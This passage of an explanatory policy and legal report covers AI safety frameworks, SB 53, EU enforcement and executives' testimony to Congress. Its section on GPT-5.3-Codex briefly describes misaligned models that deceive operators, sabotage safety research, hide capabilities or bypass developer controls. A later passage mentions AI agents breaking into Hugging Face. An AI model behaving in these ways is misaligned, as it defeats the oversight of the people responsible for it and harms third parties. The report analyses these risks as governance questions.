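For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties, and the AI Office promised to help signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a company to reduce a risk. It can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

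In Europe, therefore, if Harrow deleted its testing promise before a release, the Commission could ask whether the company's remaining tests were good enough to meet the act. An honest explanation for the change would not be enough to show compliance.

### Can a company escape by writing a vague framework?

Because SB 53 holds companies to their own words, it gives them a reason to choose those words carefully. Harrow's lawyers might consider two ways to describe its use of outside evaluators:

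- "Outside experts will test every new model for at least four weeks before release."
- "We involve outside experts where we consider it appropriate."

The attorney general could prove a breach of the longer commitment by checking dates. The shorter one is almost impossible to break because Harrow decides what is appropriate. A company that promises less runs less legal risk, so the law could make frameworks less informative than when they were voluntary.

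SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring a protocol detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. SB 53 requires only that the framework describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten subjects.

Singer and colleagues offer a reply in their report for the Carnegie Endowment, arguing that SB 53's purpose is to generate evidence for later policy. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to supply it. They treat the level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing the law, which implies that officials can correct a vague framework.

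The report's writers know the law well, and some now work for organisations with a stake in it. Michael Chen joined California's Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, both after finishing their work on the report.

SB 53 gives no agency express power to set a minimum level of detail, which is a problem for their reply. The Office of Emergency Services can issue rules accepting federal standards for incident reports, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes to definitions. The attorney general could sue a company, arguing that a framework that barely describes a required subject is not a "compliant document". That argument might work against a framework that omits outside evaluators, but Harrow's shorter sentence does mention them. California may need a new statute to make the choice that Singer and colleagues describe.

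Their point about evidence is stronger. Harrow can write a vague framework, but in its transparency report for each model it must still summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part. If three reports in a row show that outsiders took no part, a legislator can see what "appropriate" has meant in practice and propose a specific duty. John Bailey makes a related argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

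Even so, the reports need only contain summaries, and a company may redact trade secrets and security details. It must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can't check whether a redaction was justified, but an investigator could later check it against the full text.

Established companies also can't make their frameworks vaguer without anyone noticing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks before the law existed, and replacing a precise promise with a loose one is likely to count as a material modification that they have to justify. This requirement doesn't help when a new developer's first framework is vague. The European code may do more, because a company that writes one framework for both markets has to include enough detail for the Commission. Illinois auditors could help too, since a careful auditor may refuse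 to certify compliance with a commitment that nobody could test.

On 18 November 2026 Newsom recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards that every developer must follow, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Harrow could still write that it involves experts where appropriate, but it would have to undergo the required tests anyway.

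Newsom also wanted the state to be able to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, and to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

The proposals still need legislation, but California has begun to prepare for independent testing. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Anthropic's objection to SB 1047, that an agency might enforce the wrong precautions, would also apply to a state baseline. Since January 2026, companies have had to publish a summary of their risk assessments with every major release, so officials would have more information than they did in 2024.

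## 2025 and 2026: companies rewrite or depart from their safety frameworks

OpenAI removed a well-known restriction from its safety framework in April 2025, and Anthropic removed one from its own in February 2026. Both companies announced the change and published the new text. During the same period, critics accused Google and OpenAI of releasing models in breach of promises the companies had not withdrawn. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks but allows them to rewrite those frameworks. It was in force for only two of these four cases.

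### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy (the ability to act and gain resources without human help). OpenAI would rate each model before and after adding safeguards, and could release it only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower.

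In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) repeated this rule in a paper on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris, but it replaced the rule on 15 April. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company can release a model with "High" capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

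| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Allowed at High capability if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Further development | Only if risk after safeguards is high or lower | Halt at Critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework |
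| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked with chemical and biological weapons | A subject for research, without thresholds |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the evaluations | Third parties test some models, "when available and feasible" |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | A lower priority, replaced by continuous testing |
| Unsafe releases by rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards |

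The two release rules differ less than they first appear to. The old rule also let OpenAI release a very capable model if safeguards lowered its rating to medium. For biological weapons, a medium rating meant that the safeguarded model might help an expert but not someone with only basic training. OpenAI could check this by rerunning the same evaluation with the safeguards on.

OpenAI called that method flawed, and now looks for evidence about each safeguard, such as how often testers get past a model's refusals. This may be a better way to find a weak safeguard, but the framework no longer sets a fixed rating that a model must achieve. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, advises whether the remaining risk is small enough, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides.

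The cybersecurity threshold became stricter. In 2023 a model reached the Critical level if it could find and exploit serious flaws in all software projects, whereas in 2025 it only had to do so in many well-defended critical systems. The threshold for biological weapons became looser. A model that enabled anyone to make a known weapon was rated Critical in 2023 but only High in 2025.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm and because, in the company's view, many of the solutions have to come from society as a whole. It pointed to its ban on using its products for political campaigning and to its investigations of misuse. thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* disputed this reasoning. The 2023 text had defined critical persuasion as the power to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. A model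 with that power could do severe harm, and the blog post argued that the need for a wider response does not excuse OpenAI from making its own.

The clause on rivals drew criticism as well, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The framework attaches several conditions. OpenAI must:

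- rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards reduce risk less when people can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival sells a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, refusing the question protects fewer people. But the conditions are weaker than they look. After a rival releases a poorly guarded model, a second one may add little danger, so OpenAI could easily conclude that weakening its own safeguards would not raise the overall risk much. A company can also keep very few safeguards and still be more protective than a rival that has none.

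OpenAI revised this commitment before relying on the new rule, and published the new text with a list of the main changes. In April 2025 no American statute governed safety frameworks, and consumer protection law offers little recourse against a company that openly discloses its changes. No regulator appears to have challenged the revision.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress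 outstrips the necessary safety procedures.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that commitment. The new policy has chapters on recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. It sets out what the reports should contain, what the company may redact and how outside reviewers examine the reports. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

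Anthropic therefore gave up a promise to stop in certain circumstances and put more weight on planning and reporting. The new promises are easier to check because anyone can see whether a report has appeared, whereas Anthropic itself decided whether its safeguards were adequate under the old policy. But publishing a report does not hold back a dangerous model, which a pause would have done.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer might do more harm than good. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also wrote that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation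 in a statement to Business Insider. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

This argument has some merit. If Anthropic stopped for a year and nobody else did, the most capable models in use would come from companies that had accepted fewer restrictions. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a pledge to pause matters most when stopping is expensive. The argument also depends on a pause not persuading rivals to follow or legislators to act, and nobody had tried one.

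thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some went further and concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. The blog asked why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic could not. The concern extends beyond one company because legislators have built laws on these frameworks, as GovAI points out, and they will have less to copy if the industry promises less.

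The critics are right that people who relied on Anthropic's commitment to pause lost that assurance. But the law distinguishes revising a commitment from failing to keep it, and Anthropic revised this one, unless it had already trained or released a model that the old text required it to hold back. Critics of version 3.0 mainly object that Anthropic withdrew the promise, not that it had secretly broken it first.

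SB 53 had been in force for almost two months. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, but to the extent that the law covered the policy, the company met the publication rule by posting the new version and its reasons for the change on the first day. No regulator appears to have acted. Anthropic's complaint about the lack of regulation also suggests that it might accept a pause if a law required its rivals to pause too.

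Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of the policy took effect in April and May 2026. Anthropic provides a redline, a copy that marks every change, for each of them. It lists none for version 3.0, so readers have to compare two long documents to see everything that version removed.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Google concerned a promise it had made to governments. On 25 March 2025 the company let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental", without publishing a report on its safety tests. Three weeks later it published a six-page model card, a document that describes a model and how its developer tested it. One AI governance expert called the card "meager", according to a Fortune report relayed in *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*.

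On 29 August 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, as Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported. The activist group PauseAI published their letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive. Three more people have since signed, and the list includes members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) relies on three parts of the Seoul pledge:

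- to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators where appropriate;
- to provide "public transparency" about the process;
- to disclose how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part.

The letter's signatories objected that the model card contained no substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had examined the model. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the governments and other outside parties that test each model.

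A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The spokesperson said this was also true of Gemini 2.5. That answered one of the signatories' questions, but by then the public had been using the model for five months.

Google's "experimental" label is a poor defence, because people can misuse a model whatever the company calls it. Google's better argument is that none of the passages in the letter sets a deadline for publication. A company could test a model, release it and publish the results weeks later without contradicting them. The signatories asked for a timetable, which suggests that they had noticed the missing deadline.

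Google never withdrew the pledge, so if the lawmakers are right, the company failed to keep it. Their case is fairly strong on disclosure, since Google was slow to explain who had tested the model, but weak on testing, because the letter contains no evidence that the tests did not take place.

The lawmakers had no legal remedy. They signed as individuals, the Seoul pledge carried no penalty, and Britain had no statute requiring such reports. The European duties did not yet apply to a model released that spring, and California's SB 53 was not yet in force. SB 53 would now require Google to publish a transparency report by the time it released a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google might still argue that an experimental version does not count as a release.

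### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated at launch as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework requires at that level. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the missing safeguards were those against misalignment, where a model pursues something its developer did not intend. Such a model might deceive its operators, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do.

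The dispute concerns a table in the April 2025 framework. One column lists the safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, including protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition attached. The next column describes the danger of models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

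OpenAI read those words to mean that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. The company concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

The purpose of the safeguards gives OpenAI some support. If only an autonomous model could escape the company's controls, a model without autonomy might not need the safeguards. But other parts of the framework favour the critics. A table under the heading "Potential response" calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked area. An appendix also lists lack of autonomy as one of the claims that OpenAI can make to show that a model is safe from misalignment.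 This suggests that the requirement still applied to a model without autonomy, and that OpenAI was supposed to meet it by proving the lack of autonomy.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 framework, also treated cybersecurity as the trigger, describing it as the only category that activates safeguards against misalignment. That remark did not mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

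The evidence about autonomy was uncertain too. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led international tests of autonomous work. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did, but for autonomy it relied on indirect tests to conclude that the model fell short.

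If the critics' reading is correct, OpenAI did not keep its commitment. An investigator would still have to find out how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model, because the clause covers large-scale internal use, not release to customers.

SB 53 was in force, and its good-faith exception might excuse a false statement about compliance if it came from a reasonable misreading of the framework, but not a failure to comply. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the words about autonomy to its list of safeguards before the launch and explaining the change. It would struggle to argue that the safety report made this change, because it had presented the report as clarifying what the framework had always meant.

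Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### A second framework for OpenAI, and a rewrite of the first

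By the end of May 2026, OpenAI also had a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet the new state laws. It doubles as the public summary of the framework OpenAI must have under the European code. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and covers practices beyond what the law requires.

This division could matter in a case like that of GPT-5.3-Codex. The new document sorts cyber capability into tiers but does not attach particular safeguards to each. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and no deployment while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. If OpenAI skipped a safeguard that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not broken its legal framework. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI itself says the two documents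 "together describe" its practices.

In some respects the legal document is stricter than the voluntary one. It has no clause about rivals, so a competitor's unsafe release would not by itself let OpenAI accept more risk under it. It also covers "harmful manipulation", a version of the risk that OpenAI dropped in 2025, probably because the European rules cover large-scale manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

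In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in August that its evaluations had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the attack.

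The framework still contained no safeguards for a Critical model. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite.

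OpenAI had stopped some of its work on Astra but let other training and evaluations continue under stricter security. It could argue that nobody had confirmed the Critical rating, or that the new security rules were the safeguards the framework called for. On a stricter reading, a company should settle those safeguards before it continues and write them into the framework so that outsiders can check them. Whether OpenAI departed from its commitment depends on test results and internal decisions that only the company and an investigator could see.

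OpenAI's blog post *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards well beyond those in the 2025 text. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. SB 53's duty to comply may not cover practices described in a blog post, which a company can change more easily than those in a legal framework. But the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does apply to blog posts, so OpenAI could face a penalty if its account was materially false when published.

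## May 2026: testimony to Congress is challenged in court, and what perjury law reaches

On 12 May 2026 Altman testified in a federal court in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued him and the company for abandoning its charitable mission. Fortune reported six days later that the jury had ruled against Musk. Part of Altman's cross-examination concerned one sentence from his 2023 Senate testimony.

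### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Kennedy suggested that Altman might run the new agency, then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied, "No, I'm paid enough for health insurance, I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him that he needed a lawyer, according to PoweredbyAI's *Who trusts Sam Altman?* (2026).

Three years later Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, accused Altman of not telling the Senate about his financial interest in OpenAI, which he held through a Y Combinator fund. Y Combinator is the start-up investor that Altman ran from 2014 to 2019. Altman was a limited partner in the fund, meaning he owned a share of it but did not manage it. The fund had invested in OpenAI, so his share became more valuable if OpenAI did.

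Altman agreed that he had not mentioned the interest, but said he thought people understood what it means to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) notes that Altman has repeatedly denied having a *direct* stake, a qualification he left out in 2023. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that Altman's lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

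The interest may not have been a secret. According to Rude Vulture, a little-known website, one trial witness said it had appeared on OpenAI's site "for as long as I can remember". If it was there in May 2023, Altman has a good answer to the charge that he hid it, although a senator at the hearing might not have read the page.

Molo also showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. The largest, worth $1.7 billion, was in Helion Energy, a fusion power company Altman first invested in in 2015. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022, a few months before he spoke to the Senate, and that he recused himself from the deal the two companies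 signed in 2024. None of these holdings is equity in OpenAI, so they do not make his answer to the Senate false, but they do show that he could profit from OpenAI's growth without owning its shares.

### Three federal crimes

A prosecutor who wanted to charge someone with lying to Congress would consider obstruction of a congressional inquiry (18 U.S.C. 1505) as well as perjury and false statements. Obstruction ordinarily carries the same five-year maximum prison sentence as the other two.

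Perjury requires a lawful oath before a competent body. In *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court overturned a union leader's conviction because prosecutors had not proved that enough members of a House committee were present when he testified for it to be competent. Proving perjury also requires two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and independent evidence such as a document.

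The false-statement law does not require a second witness. It also punishes hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but silence alone is rarely enough for a conviction. In 2008 a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a government official who had not disclosed all his dealings with a lobbyist, because no law had clearly required him to volunteer the information.

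Obstruction means "corruptly" impeding an inquiry by either house or one of its committees. In 1991 an appeals court found "corruptly" too vague to cover lies to Congress and overturned the conviction of John Poindexter, a former national security adviser. Congress responded in 1996 by defining the word as acting with an improper purpose, including by making a "false or misleading statement" or withholding information.

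| | Perjury | False statements | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Setting in Congress | Sworn testimony before a competent committee | Administrative matters, or a committee's investigation or review | An inquiry or investigation |
| State of mind | The witness did not believe the statement | The speaker knew it was false | An improper purpose |
| Literally true but misleading answer | Not a crime | Generally not a crime | Possibly a crime |

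Altman swore in 2023 to tell "the truth, the whole truth, nothing but the truth", according to Tech Policy Press's transcript. The perjury statute punishes a witness for saying something false, but not for leaving out part of the truth.

The transcript of the May 2025 hearing records no oath, so prosecutors would probably have to rely on the false-statement or obstruction law. They would then have to show that the hearing, which was about how to win the AI race, counted as an investigation, review or inquiry.

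Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges under any of the three statutes. That period ends in May 2028 for the 2023 testimony and in May 2030 for the 2025 hearing.

### Was the equity answer a crime?

The leading case on evasive testimony is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. A creditor's lawyer asked him under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston answered that his company had held an account in Zurich for about six months.

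That was true, but Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva for several years. A jury convicted him of perjury, and the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. It held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means to mislead. The questioner has to notice that the witness has not answered and ask again.

Altman's case depends on the meaning of "equity". He held an interest in the Y Combinator fund, which held an interest in OpenAI, so in the narrow sense he had no equity in OpenAI himself. PoweredbyAI calls his answer "technically true". On that reading, *Bronston* protects him even if he knew his answer would mislead Kennedy.

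A prosecutor would argue that ordinary people use "equity" more loosely. Kennedy had asked about money, not about the legal form of Altman's investments, and "I have no equity" sounds like a claim to have no financial stake. If the sentence meant that, it was false and *Bronston* does not apply. But the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Altman understood his words in that sense. His explanation in Oakland, that people know what passive ownership is, suggests he did not.

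Materiality is less of an obstacle, because a statement only has to be capable of influencing the body that hears it. The senators were weighing a chief executive's advice on how to regulate his own industry, and a witness is more persuasive when he has no financial stake. Altman's lawyers would reply that the exchange was a joke about his pay, that no senator was deciding anything about his finances, and that the holding was indirect. Materiality would also depend partly on the size of the holding.

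The false-statement law would not help the prosecutor much. Most courts allow the same defence of literal truth under it, and a concealment charge would require that Altman had a legal duty to list his investments, the same requirement that freed Safavian. Of the three charges, only obstruction might cover an answer that was merely misleading. The prosecutor would still have to show that Altman meant to impede an inquiry, which may be difficult because the hearing was about rules for AI.

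A conviction on the known facts is therefore unlikely. The cross-examination was still useful for judging Altman's testimony, because Molo could ask about the fund by name, which Kennedy had not done. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo used Altman's answer to Kennedy as part of a longer attack on his honesty, which included testimony from four former colleagues. A lawyer may use a misleading answer to persuade a jury not to trust a witness, whether or not the answer was a crime.

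### Was the licensing recommendation?

Altman's advice to create a licensing agency is further from perjury than his answer about equity, because it was an opinion. A prosecutor would have to prove that he did not hold it when he testified, and a different opinion two years later is weak evidence of that. Evidence from the spring of 2023 would be stronger, such as a message in which he called licensing a bad idea that would please the senators, but no such message has become public. His written answers in June 2023 again supported licensing for future models, though less specifically.

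He testified under oath that outside experts review and audit "any new system" before OpenAI releases it. That statement is easier to test, because a single release without outside experts would have contradicted it. The defence would then have to argue about what counts as a new system or an audit. Senators and journalists have paid far more attention to the licensing recommendation, although a court could do much less about it.

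### The right to change sides on a law

Altman has continued to oppose the kind of rule he once recommended. Three weeks after his cross-examination, he urged Congress to reject pre-release approvals and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

The First Amendment protects the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances", which covers lobbying by companies. A company may ask for a law, oppose it later, and do both for selfish reasons. Two Supreme Court cases extended this protection to lobbying meant to hurt competitors.

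In the first, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railroads that had campaigned for laws hostile to trucking. The railroads' publicity firm had made some of its material look like the work of independent groups. The Court held that the campaign did not break antitrust law, even though the railroads wanted to damage their rivals and had deceived the public. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company claimed that a union and the large mine operators had lobbied for a higher minimum wage on government coal contracts to drive small mines out of business. The Court held that this lobbying did not break antitrust law either.

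Lawyers call the resulting rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, and lower courts have applied it to many claims outside antitrust. Even if a start-up could prove that OpenAI recommended licenses in 2023 to keep smaller rivals out of the market, and dropped the idea when it no longer needed the protection, the start-up would have no antitrust claim over either position.

The doctrine does not cover a "sham", in which a company uses a government process only to harass a competitor and does not care about the result. It is also no defence to bribery or perjury.

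There are also practical reasons for the protection. Bills differ, evidence changes, and a company that risked a lawsuit whenever it changed its mind would probably tell legislators very little. Legislators can still give the company's next recommendation less weight, ask its executives to explain the change, or pass the law anyway.

### How earlier cases ended

The best-known dispute over executives' testimony concerns tobacco. On 14 April 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive, and each said he believed it was not. Internal documents made public soon afterwards showed that people inside the industry had long thought it was.

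The Justice Department ended its criminal inquiry in 1999, after several years, without charging any of the seven executives with perjury. They had testified about their own beliefs, so a prosecutor would have had to prove what each of them privately thought. Documents could show what the companies' scientists had concluded, but that would not have been enough.

The department instead sued the companies under the civil provisions of the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote to fight organised crime. In a civil case, it had to prove only that its account was more likely true than not. It could also rely on decades of advertisements, press statements and research, so its case did not depend on seven short answers. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about smoking, including its addictiveness.

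The tobacco companies argued on appeal that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protected their statements to legislators. The appeals court ruled in 2009 that the doctrine does not cover deliberate misrepresentation. The remedies were modest. The companies had to stop using terms such as "light" and publish corrective statements, which did not appear until 2017. An earlier ruling had prevented the government from recovering their past profits.

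Prosecutors have done better when they had a record that contradicted the witness. In 2017 Roger Stone, an adviser to Donald Trump, told the House Intelligence Committee that he had not communicated in writing with the man he described as his intermediary to WikiLeaks, but prosecutors had texts and emails between the two men. In 2019 a jury convicted Stone of obstruction, witness tampering and five counts of making false statements, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Trump commuted the sentence before Stone began serving it, then pardoned him.

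The baseball pitcher Roger Clemens told a House committee in 2008 that he had never used steroids or human growth hormone. His denial was clear, but the prosecution's case depended heavily on his former trainer, whose honesty the defence attacked. A jury acquitted Clemens of all six charges in 2012, including two of perjury.

Testimony about AI safety tests could resemble either case. A developer's servers hold test logs, dated messages and launch approvals, the kind of evidence prosecutors used to convict Stone. But if a witness says only that the company's testing was rigorous, the trial would depend on competing experts' views of what "rigorous" means.

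### Jensen Huang before the Senate Banking Committee

In December 2026 senators challenged earlier assurances by another executive, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. The company designs the chips that AI developers use to train and run their most advanced models, and American export rules forbid the sale of its best chips to China. Huang had told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

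On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee something different: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that the Justice Department is investigating for possible smuggling. Jensen Huang had had an affair with one of its executives, Alice Huang, whom American officials link to a Chinese spy agency. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang said he never gave her sensitive information or believed she was a spy.

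Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, read the interview back to Huang and said he had lied to the public and to investors. She repeatedly reminded him that he was under oath. When she asked whether his earlier statements about Megaspeed were true, he did not answer yes or no, but said, "I made statements that were truthful." Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* describes the exchange. Republicans were just as harsh. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska said, "I don't believe a single word that you say," as quoted in Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026).

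Huang's interview cannot be perjury, because he gave it to a news organisation and not under oath. If what he said in it was false, claims from investors would be more likely. Perjury law could apply to his 3 December testimony, in which he told a Senate committee under oath that his earlier statements had been truthful.

A prosecutor would need to know what Huang knew at the time of his November 2025 interview. He testified that he learned of a government investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, after it seemed reluctant to let Nvidia inspect all its boxes of equipment. Huang said he could not recall when he learned of the listing and had heard the details only that week. Saying "I do not recall" is perjury if the witness does remember, but proving it usually takes a document or a colleague's testimony that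 the witness was told.

Huang's prepared statement also allowed for the possibility that he was mistaken. "It is my belief", he said, that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. To prove perjury, a prosecutor would have to show that he did not hold that belief. The tobacco executives had also phrased their testimony about nicotine as a statement of belief.

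Teter had testified to two House committees the day before, and lawmakers said that he contradicted Huang. One point concerned a request by Alice Huang for a job at Nvidia. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks said after Teter's session that Jensen Huang had not mentioned the request in his interview on the Tuesday, but WKYU reports that Meeks said Huang had described it there. Huang confirmed the request to the Senate on the Thursday. If nobody asked him about it on the Tuesday, leaving it out was probably not a crime, so the transcript of that interview matters more than either account.

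Senators asked Huang to preserve his records, including messages on his personal phone. Engadget reported that he had already told the House he deleted messages with Trump. Deleting a message is not obstruction in itself, but deleting one to keep it from a known inquiry can be. After the senators' public request, Huang would find it hard to claim he didn't know about the inquiry.

The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the president can dismiss its head. Trump had pressed for Huang's return after Huang briefly resigned in November, and defended him online during the hearing. Reporters asked Huang afterwards about a possible pardon, and he did not respond, according to Associated Press coverage carried by WHDH.

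### Precise questions and documents

Under *Bronston*, the questioner is responsible for closing the gaps in an answer, and committees could do more of this. If Kennedy had asked whether Altman had "any direct or indirect financial interest in OpenAI, or in any company that does business with it", a plain no would have been false. On safety, senators could ask which outside experts tested a named model, on what dates, and whether the company released it before they had finished. An investigator can check answers to those questions more easily than a general assurance that the company takes testing seriously.

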